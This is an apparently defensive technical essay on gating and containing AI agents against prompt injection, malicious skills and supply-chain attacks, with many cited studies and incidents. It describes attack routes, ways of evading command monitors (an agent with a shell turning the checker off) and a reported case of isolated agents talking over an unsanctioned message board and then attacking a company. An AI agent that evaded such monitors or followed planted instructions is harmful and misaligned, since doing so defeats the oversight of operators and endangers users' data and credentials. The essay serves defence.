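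By default, FIDES also replaces untrusted tool results with references, and only a quarantined model without tools can read the results themselves. In Microsoft's example, that model writes a two-sentence summary for the main model to reason over. The summary is free text, so an attacker can influence its wording even though the main model never sees the original. FIDES therefore labels the summary untrusted, and a developer who removed the label would restore the vulnerability. The documentation doesn't give any measurements of security or lost usefulness.

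Any system of this kind needs a way to relax the rules. FIDES can let values from small sets, such as yes or no, pass a policy on the ground that they carry little. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell afterwards whether a particular value was an intended exception or a leak. Their answer is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label made up of U for untrusted and S for secret. Combining two values combines their labels. A programmer who wants to trust a value has to write `endorse`, which can remove the U and leave the S:

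{U, S} → {S}

An action that doesn't accept untrusted data can now use the value, but the value still can't go into a public comment. An auditor can find every exception by searching the program for that word.

A machine-checked proof shows that untrusted or secret values can't affect results outside their label except through whether the program finishes, and that endorsing a value doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. An agent written in the language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the AgentDojo banking tasks. It was about as useful as CaMeL with the policy checks turned off. The proof covers policy enforcement, so a badly chosen policy or a careless `endorse` can still let an attack through.

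Under the endorsement rule that Seip and colleagues propose, a component that has never seen the candidate value first works out what the answer should be from trusted sources, such as the user's contacts or the privileged model's own knowledge. Ordinary code then compares the candidate with that expectation. For the request about coloured text, the privileged model might list the packages it knows for the job, and "termcolor" would pass if it is on the list. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a value they chose accepted. Asking a second model whether the value looks right would be weaker, because a name can include text that persuades the model to approve it.

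A successful match confirms that the name is the expected one, but the current release under that name may still be harmful. The altered Cline release, for example, had the name its users expected. The agent can use the endorsed name to request a package, but the package should still go through the gate like any other artifact.

### Masking parts of a page

A web page mixes a site's own buttons and menus with text from strangers, so an agent that works from the screen has to plan from input that includes untrusted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) covers the parts written by strangers with placeholders such as "user comment" before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs something from a covered part, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies whether the answer must be a yes or no, a number,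 a date or a choice from a list.

The team built ten websites with ten tasks each and tested three agents. All three kept their success rates, even on tasks that needed covered text, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to process. In a separate test, strengthened attacks from an existing benchmark all failed. On a copy of GitLab, a real web application for software projects, the agents lost a little usefulness. They regained it when the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved, but this brings back the problem of users tiring of approvals.

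The guarantee depends on an honest site owner and correct labels for every part of the page. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough when they labelled three sites by hand. For sites without labels, they had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, and they report high agreement with human labels. Seip and colleagues got a much worse result when they tested this approach with Qwen3.8-27B, which missed 44.1% of the untrusted free text.

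SA-CUA starts with the whole screen covered and uncovers only what fixed rules identify as trusted. A missing rule then leaves the agent without a button it needs, whereas in a system that covers only what rules identify as untrusted, it would expose the agent to an attacker's text. SA-CUA also blocks clicks in untrusted regions, since a stranger's comment can contain a button. In its designers' own tests, which excluded attacks on sites the user had chosen to trust, it left no untrusted free text visible. On one set of tasks, it completed 86.2%, compared with 18.5% for a version of CaMeL adapted to computer screens, and no attack succeeded against it.

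A gate could hide parts of a document in the same way. For the package update, the agent might see the list of changed files and the README's headings, with each passage hidden until the agent asks a question about it. If the package's author wrote the headings, the gate would need to hide them too.

### The check at the moment of use

All these designs assume that the agent receives the content the gate reviewed. Suppose the maintainers of the invented package remove the note, and the gate clears the corrected update as artifact A-0431, with a size of 2,090 bytes and the shortened digest 5e1c. The agent installs it two weeks later. By then, someone may have replaced the file, or the approval may no longer be valid. A small program, here called the loader, checks both the file and its approval at the moment of use. The loader has to be separate from the agent's language model, which could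 skip the check by mistake or because an attacker told it to.

| Change since the review | Failed check | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|
| somebody altered the archive | size or digest | rejects the copy and sends it back to intake |
| somebody edited the manifest | signature | rejects the record and asks the gate for a new one |
| the expiry date has passed | date | holds the artifact for another scan |
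| the gate has adopted a new policy | policy version and digest | holds the artifact until the gate has applied the new policy |
| the gate has withdrawn its approval | latest entry in the log | holds the artifact |

When a policy changes, the gate can often apply the new rules to existing findings without a new scan. The artifact does need a new scan if the policy requires a check that nobody has run.

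Checking the log prevents a replay, in which an attacker presents an old record. A manifest that cleared A-0431 in October still has a valid signature after the gate revokes the approval in November. Only a later log entry or an expiry date shows that the approval is out of date.

Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, describes a working version of the first row. Caleta is a program that starts language models on a local computer, and a model file is an artifact like any other. For a file a, with size b and digest h in its manifest, it goes ahead only if

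|a| = b and SHA256(a) = h

Here |a| is the file's actual size in bytes. The digest alone would detect any change, so the size adds little security, but comparing it is a quick way to catch a truncated or swapped file. Caleta also fails closed, so it does not start if the file is missing or unreadable.

Fisa is careful about what the condition leaves open. It doesn't establish that the manifest is truthful or that the file is safe to open. Caleta's manifests have no signatures, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the manifest will pass. The file can also change between the check and the loading:

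1. The loader computes the digest, which matches.
2. Another program replaces the file.
3. The agent opens the file by name and gets the replacement.

This is the same kind of timing attack that ClamAV fixed in its quarantine functions. Fisa's remedy is immutable or otherwise protected storage. The loader can copy the artifact to a place where only it can write, compute the digest of that copy, and give the agent read access to the same copy. Files unpacked from an archive need the same protection, because an agent that can write to its own skills folder could alter a cleared skill and the digest of the original archive would still match.

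A stored digest is useful only if the program that loads the artifact checks the artifact against it. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the security firm AIR found that four coding agents did not check that the plugin they loaded was the reviewed version users had pinned. Two of the four had a fix by September.

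### A chain of checks for package registries

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes a longer series of checks for registries of AI packages. The checks mainly target dependency confusion, in which an installer looks for a company's private package but fetches a stranger's package with the same name and a higher version number from a public registry. Ordinary settings can prevent this, but if they are wrong, nothing in the installed package shows where it came from. In McCann's design, the publisher and the registry therefore both sign each package, and the user stores the fingerprint of the registry's key.

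| Level | The installer compares | A match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the digest of each file | nobody changed a file |
| 2 | a digest of the whole contents | this is one particular version |
| 3 | the publisher's signature | the publisher signed this package's description |
| 4 | the digest of the compressed archive | the archive is unchanged since packaging |
| 5 | the registry's signature and key fingerprint | this registry distributed the package |
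| 6 | a link to a log of the package's development | the recorded history is intact |

The installer always checks levels 1 to 3. A strict mode adds levels 4 and 5, and a full mode adds level 6. Each level gives a separate result, so the installer can report that the publisher's signature is valid but the registry is wrong. In McCann's measurements on a small package, verification typically took one or two milliseconds, so speed is no reason to skip the first five levels. At level 6, a remote log would add network delays.

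The order isn't ideal for a gate. Levels 1 and 2 require the installer to unpack the archive, and ordinary installations skip level 4, where the comparison can happen before unpacking. A hostile archive could therefore reach the unpacking program before its digest has been checked. Neither signature, as McCann describes them, covers the file that holds the level 4 digest, so an attacker could replace both the archive and that file. A gate's own signed manifest avoids both problems, because the loader can check the digest of the complete archive before opening it.

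In the Cline case, a thief with only the publishing token could not have produced the publisher's signature at level 3. A thief who also had the signing key could have passed every level that an ordinary installation checks. McCann excludes stolen keys and compromised registry servers from the analysis, and does not address lookalike names. The registry may scan a package before signing it, but none of the six levels tests whether the code is harmful.

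The registry occasionally replaces its keys and publishes the dates when each one was valid. An installer checks the signature's date against those dates, so older packages still pass after the key changes. But the key also signs that date, so someone who stole a retired key could backdate a new signature. A gate is therefore safer relying on the date of the entry in its own log.

### Content that changes after the review

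A digest covers an artifact's bytes, including the text of any web address in them, but not what the server at that address sends back. If the script in the package update downloads a program from the address on line 7, the script's digest stays d82b even if the server's owner replaces the program.

Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports a June demonstration by AIR. AIR got a harmless fake skill past every scanner it tried, then swapped the content behind an outside link. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Voice assistants had a similar weakness years earlier. Amazon reviewed Alexa skills before publishing them, but a skill's answers could come from the developer's own server, so the developer could change them after approval.

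Attackers can also change the artifact. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on the skills.sh registry in which attackers copied existing skills, left them harmless until many people had installed them, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, counting repeat installations by the same user. Checking the digest at loading would have caught these changes, because the new version's bytes differ from the reviewed ones, but it would not catch a change to content that a skill only links to.

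The most reliable way to handle links is to store the linked content. The gate fetches the page as a separate artifact, reviews it, and gives the agent the stored copy under its own digest. The agent must then be unable to load the live page. If the operating system or network blocks every address except the gate's storage, a fetch from anywhere else will fail even if the agent follows a skill's instructions to try it.

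Stored copies don't suit skills that need current data. A skill that looks up the weather needs today's forecast, so the gate has to treat each response as a new artifact. A forecast fits a fixed schema well because it consists of a few numbers and a choice among conditions such as rain or snow. An agent with publishing credentials shouldn't load a live page of installation instructions, which doesn't fit such a schema well.

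The gate can rescan stored artifacts when a scanner gets new rules, which may reveal malware that nobody recognised at the first review. It can also fetch linked pages again and check whether their digests have changed. Pages with dates or advertisements change often, however, and the check misses a server that sends the gate and the agent different pages. Refetching links is therefore mostly useful for finding careless attackers and honest pages that someone has since taken over.

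### Withdrawing an approval

Once the gate has logged a withdrawal, loaders that check the log refuse the artifact. A loader that can't reach the log should hold the artifact. If that would stop too much work, the operator can rely on short expiry dates instead, but these require more frequent renewals. If 900 artifacts are in use with a 30-day limit and evenly spread renewals, the gate renews 30 a day, and an artifact can remain usable for up to 30 days after its withdrawal. A one-day limit reduces that delay to at most a day, but the gate has to renew all 900 every day.

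A withdrawal should also cover whatever the gate made from the artifact. A rebuilt copy or a set of extracted values has its own digest, so a loader that checks only for the original's digest would still accept it. Each derived item's manifest therefore needs to include the digest of the item's source.

Copies that agents have already installed are harder to deal with. After the skills.sh campaign, Vercel, which owns the registry, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills researchers had identified, but users still had to delete their installed copies by hand. An operator with a complete log can delete the artifact from every agent that received it. The agents may also have to start new conversations, since Lee and colleagues found that a planted instruction could keep working after its source was gone. Notes or files that an agent wrote after reading the artifact also need review.

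If the artifact ran, the operator also has to assume that it copied any credentials it could reach. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign that spread password-stealing software through fake projects, more than 800 of which posed as skills or tool servers for AI agents. The security company Island, which investigated the campaign, recommends isolating the affected machine and revoking its browser sessions, API tokens, and cloud and developer credentials. Changing passwords isn't enough because the software also steals logged-in sessions. Island also advises companies to keep a catalogue of reviewed skills and monitor how agents download new ones. If agents can install skills only from the catalogue, deleting an entry stops every agent from installing that skill.

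## Failures that remain when every stage works as designed

Even error-free review would leave some dangers, because it checks artifacts one at a time, assesses them mainly by their contents, and covers only material that people submit to it.

### Material that never reaches the gate

An agent reads much more than the packages and pages it fetches on purpose. Suppose it looks up an order in the company's database and gets an error message that quotes the order's comment field. A customer wrote that comment, so untrusted text has entered the agent's conversation through a tool the operator trusts.

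McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, distinguishes four levels at which injected text can persist. At the first and lowest, the text disappears when the session ends. At the second, the agent saves it to long-term memory, and it comes back in every later session. At the third, it travels in a message to a second agent. At the fourth and highest, it sits in a database or memory store that several agents share, and any of them may read it, including agents in systems the operator doesn't control.

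Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody planned. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and many later attacked the company Hugging Face.

The remedy is to list everything that can add text to the agent's conversation and send each source through the gate. McKerchar recommends logging every write to memory as a security event and inspecting messages between agents. Each memory entry should also record where its text came from, so that a note based on a stranger's web page isn't later mistaken for the agent's own knowledge.

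Reviewing each tool call slows the agent down. If it makes 200 tool calls in an hour and each review takes two seconds, it spends nearly seven minutes waiting. A list of channels to review also covers only those its author thought of. At Cline, an attacker could use the shared cache to connect the bug-sorting agent with the release job, although nobody built it for that purpose. The number of unlisted channels falls only if the operating system or network limits what the agent can write to and connect to.

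### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

Suppose an agent has two skills. One reads and totals the user's expense files but has no network access. The other posts a weekly update to a public page but can't open files. A reviewer would reasonably clear both. But if the user asks for an update on the week's work, the agent may read the expenses with the first skill and publish them with the second.

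*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the general rule. It defines what a skill can do as every ordered sequence of its capabilities, written G. For two skills A and B,

G(A) ∪ G(B) ⊆ G(A + B)

In the example, G(A) contains only "read" and G(B) only "post". Together they also allow "read, then post" and "post, then read", and the first is the leak. If the combination is safe, each skill is safe, but skills that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The number of sequences also grows quickly, from four with two capabilities to 15 with three and 64 with four.

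In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how often two skills together have a forbidden combination of capabilities that neither has alone. They labelled 1,520 ClawHub skills with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. Individually, 651 skills had none of the ten. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 47,075 (22.25%) had at least one forbidden combination.

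Most of these alarms were false, partly because the labels came from text patterns that also match ordinary prose. One person checked 200 of the matches, and after weighting, 18.2% were real risks. From this, the team estimates that about 4% of all pairs are risky. The estimate is rough because the reviewer worked alone and had already seen the verdicts of two language models.

Reviewing combinations of skills by hand is slow. An agent with 30 skills has 435 pairs, which take 145 hours to review at 20 minutes each. If software first flags suspicious pairs at the rate Wang and colleagues found, about 97 remain to be reviewed, which takes 32 hours, and perhaps 18 of them are real problems. Adding a 31st skill creates another 30 pairs. The original 30 skills also form 4,060 groups of three.

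Wang and colleagues propose a faster check, which takes less than a millisecond. It pools the capabilities of all installed skills and raises an alarm when a new skill completes a forbidden combination. But it reports only combinations that are new to the set, so once an agent has one skill that reads files and another that uses the network, a third skill that does either raises no alarm for that combination. An agent with its own shell could do both without any skills. The check therefore helps most when the operator keeps capabilities apart, for example by running the expense skill in an agent without network access. Even then, someone has to decide what to do when a user does want expenses in the weekly update.

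Researchers disagree on how much combining skills changes an agent's behaviour. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), attacks succeeded in at most 1.4% of runs on average when the agent had only one of two skills, and in about 34% to 36% when it had both. Wang and colleagues found no such effect. They asked six models to download and run a file, and the models complied in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills installed and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues requested the harmful action outright, so the models didn't need a skill to suggest it. In the other test, one skill found a target and the second acted on it.

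### The same request in two skills

A reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a skill that asks for the user's email password is stealing it. A skill that sorts mail may need the password, but a currency converter that asks for it is probably stealing it.

Counting suspicious lines doesn't help much in telling malicious skills from harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the pattern-matching tool YARA raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one, and the medians were nearly equal.

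Reviewers therefore compare a skill's behaviour with its stated purpose, which *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) treats as the central question in an audit. ClawHub does this too. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, an analysis by the security company CertiK, reports that ClawHub's instructions describe its reviewing model as an "incoherence detector", not a malware classifier. This comparison catches the currency converter. But the skill's author writes the statement of purpose, so a thief who wants email passwords can publish a skill for sorting email. The reviewer then has to check who published the skill and who owns the server it contacts.

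Even when a skill's purpose is honest, a particular organisation may have reason not to allow it. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) examined 29,257 ClawHub skills that all three scanners and the registry's own model had rated clean. The instructions in 705 of them included an action that many operators forbid, usually downloading a program and running it in one step. Software is commonly installed this way, but under widely used security standards, organisations should block scripts they haven't authorised. A two-person startup may accept a skill that a bank would block.

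Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the 705 skills by hand. They confirmed 92 and found no sign of malicious intent in any of those. One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705, because its catalogue repeats the same installation line in each. The other 199 come from 134 publishers.

A gate can handle such differences by applying the operator's own list of forbidden actions as well as the scanners' findings. But it judges the skill's instructions, and an agent often doesn't follow them exactly. When Taneja and Weber had an agent follow the documentation of 39 skills, only two of its 144 commands matched the documentation word for word. Another 50 were of a kind that appeared in none of the documented code. All 50 were ordinary shell commands, so the agent did nothing more dangerous than the documentation had suggested, but the operator can't count on that. The system also needs to check each action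 against the operator's list just before the agent takes it.

### False statements in valid files

A supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF with the right layout, no scripts and no text addressed to an AI model, but someone has replaced the supplier's bank account number with another valid one. Every scanner can work correctly and still report nothing. A fixed schema doesn't help either, because its account number field accepts any valid number.

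The same problem affects documentation. If a README says that a function lists old backups when it deletes them, an agent that trusts the README may destroy data. This can happen without any hidden instructions, because its author may have made a mistake.

The remedy is to check important values against a source that the artifact's author can't change. In a payment system described in an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, the model may read an amount from an email, but ordinary code checks the payment against the company's spending limits, approved vendors and recorded balance. In the article's example, the agent can't approve more than $50,000, and a person must approve anything above $10,000. A false invoice for $1.2 million fails these checks, but one for $8,000 from an approved vendor passes. The money still goes to that vendor if the code also takes the account number from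 the company's own records.

This works only where an independent record exists. A company has a record of its suppliers' accounts, but probably has nothing that could confirm a stranger's claim that a software bug appears only on Tuesdays. For decisions with no fixed rule to check against, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, O'Reilly's article recommends keeping the resulting actions reversible and asking a person when the stakes are high.

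### Badges, warnings and routine approval

A badge such as "scanned" summarizes several narrow checks in one word, which a user may take to mean that the skill is safe. They may then give it access to a mailbox, which they would never have given to an unknown program. If this happens often, the review can make things worse. Suppose it reduces the share of harmful skills from 1% to 0.1%, but the extra access raises the damage from each harmful skill from $500 to $50,000. The expected loss per skill rises from $5 to $50.

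ClawHub tells its reviewing model that "Benign" doesn't mean safe, but a user who sees only the label may not know that. The absence of a warning can be just as misleading. CertiK uploaded a test skill with a programming error that let an outside server run code on the user's machine. ClawHub's own review marked the skill as suspicious while VirusTotal's result was pending. The skill installed without a meaningful warning because the registry's software in effect treated "pending" as a pass.

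Too many warnings can cause a similar problem. McKerchar writes that people approve requests automatically when they get too many. Taneja and Weber cite OpenClaw's published roadmap, which describes users turning on unattended mode when prompts arrive faster than they can read them. Holzbauer and colleagues add that false alarms may reduce trust in the whole system of skills. These accounts are plausible, but none of the three works measured how a badge or a run of warnings changes what people approve, so the size of the effect is unclear.

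In a test by Taneja and Weber, a program that checked an agent's commands interrupted it 170 times over 53 skills, or 3.2 times per skill. Allowing ordinary shell commands without approval would have reduced this to about 0.5 per skill, but nobody would have looked at those commands.

A long period without trouble can also create too much confidence. Suppose a rule lets an agent act alone after ten approved actions in a row. Like Canary's clean results on harmless inputs, this short record proves little. At the 95% confidence level, ten clean actions can't rule out a true failure rate as high as 25.9%, and ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 clean actions. Even those 59 show only how the agent behaves while someone is checking its work. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes a program with such a rule, acknowledge that its default setting is ten.

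A badge should state what somebody checked, on which version and when, and the operator should set the agent's permissions regardless of the badge. Some users will still read "checked for known malware on October 5" and conclude that the skill is safe.

### When the scanner is compromised

Scanners are third-party software too, and attackers have good reasons to target them. A scanner runs inside many organisations, often next to valuable credentials, and people expect it to open every file.

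Trivy is a free scanner, maintained by the security company Aqua Security, that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that attackers took over Trivy's release process on March 19, 2026. They published a malicious version of the scanner and moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy automatically on GitHub. These tags are labels that point to particular versions of the code, so anyone whose automated checks referred to a moved tag got the attackers' code without changing anything.

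That code first collected passwords, access tokens and keys from the machine and then ran the normal Trivy scan, so users saw the results they expected. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge next to each altered tag. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have arranged this by locking the tags after moving them.

The attackers first gained access in late February. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, much as Cline's team had deleted the wrong token a few weeks earlier. Wiz, a cloud security company, also traces the attack to credentials left over from the earlier breach. On March 23, Openwall (2026) carried a warning that the attack was still going on, after the attackers had returned and published two more malicious versions.

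Aqua Security recommends referring to such components by their full commit digest, since nobody can point a digest at different code. A gate should do this for all its scanners and run them without credentials or network access. The Trivy malware would then have had no credentials to steal and no network access to send data out.

An isolated scanner can still be made to give false results. A malicious version could report "not found" for one attacker's packages and work correctly on everything else. Daily tests with known harmful files would be unlikely to reveal this, but a second scanner from another company might, if it checks for the same threats.

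A pinned scanner also gets no new rules or security fixes until someone updates it, so each new version has to go through the gate like any other artifact. A waiting period would have helped, since the malicious program was available for only about three hours and the altered component for about twelve. But the attackers copied the dates of the original versions, some of them years old, so a gate that relied on those dates would have treated the new code as old. The gate should measure the waiting period from the day it first received a given digest. Aqua Security says its commercial product was unaffected partly because it adopts new Trivy code late and only after a security review.

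### Detection or containment

Many security specialists conclude from failures like these that effort should go into limiting what an agent can do. CertiK argues that a platform has to assume some dangerous skills will pass review, and should run each third-party skill in a sandbox with its own permissions. CertiK sells a skill scanner, so it is arguing partly against its own interest. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that without isolation between a skill and the agent, a malicious skill can do anything the agent can once it is installed.

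O'Reilly's article argues more generally that recognising a disguised instruction is an open-ended problem, because the attacker can keep inventing new disguises, whereas checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer, whatever persuaded the agent to propose it. The same check covers several failures that a gate can't, including instructions that arrive in an error message and skills that were each cleared but are harmful in combination.

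Containment also has gaps. The article describes a 2025 case in which researchers at the security company Noma showed that instructions in a web form could make an AI agent in Salesforce's software send customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. McKerchar notes that a sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing the credentials it needs for its work, and that strict limits on network access prevent it from doing research or using new services. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents as agents become more capable.

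In the test with 53 skills, Taneja and Weber's program for checking actions stopped every forbidden action the agent attempted, which happened with 23 of the skills. But nobody was trying to evade the program. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways, the program recognised an average of 52%, and none that split the danger across several commands. It also runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent with a shell could turn it off.

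A program that checks one command at a time can't detect harms that don't appear in any single action, though a reviewer who reads the whole skill can notice them. Taneja and Weber found three kinds of these harms among the skills that ClawHub had declined to clear: sending messages to a fixed recipient without asking, automating an account while avoiding detection, and requesting far more private data than the task needs.

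GitHub Next defends Canary as a practical but imperfect gate that reduces the amount of hostile material reaching the more capable agent and records each decision. CertiK likewise says that scanning catches careless attacks and helps people decide what to investigate.

Gating and containment also multiply each other's effect. If a gate stops 90% of harmful artifacts and containment prevents 90% of the damage from the rest, only 1% of the original damage remains. More remains if the artifacts that pass the gate are also the hardest to contain, and a skilled attacker would try to produce such artifacts. An operator who can implement only one of the two should usually start with containment, because it also limits damage from material that bypasses the gate. But if an agent needs publishing credentials to do its job, containment can remove only part of the risk, and reviewing what the agent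 reads matters much more.

The record is useful even when the review approved a harmful skill, because the operator can use it to find every agent that received the skill. A log of blocked actions alone would omit any agent that loaded the skill but attempted nothing forbidden.
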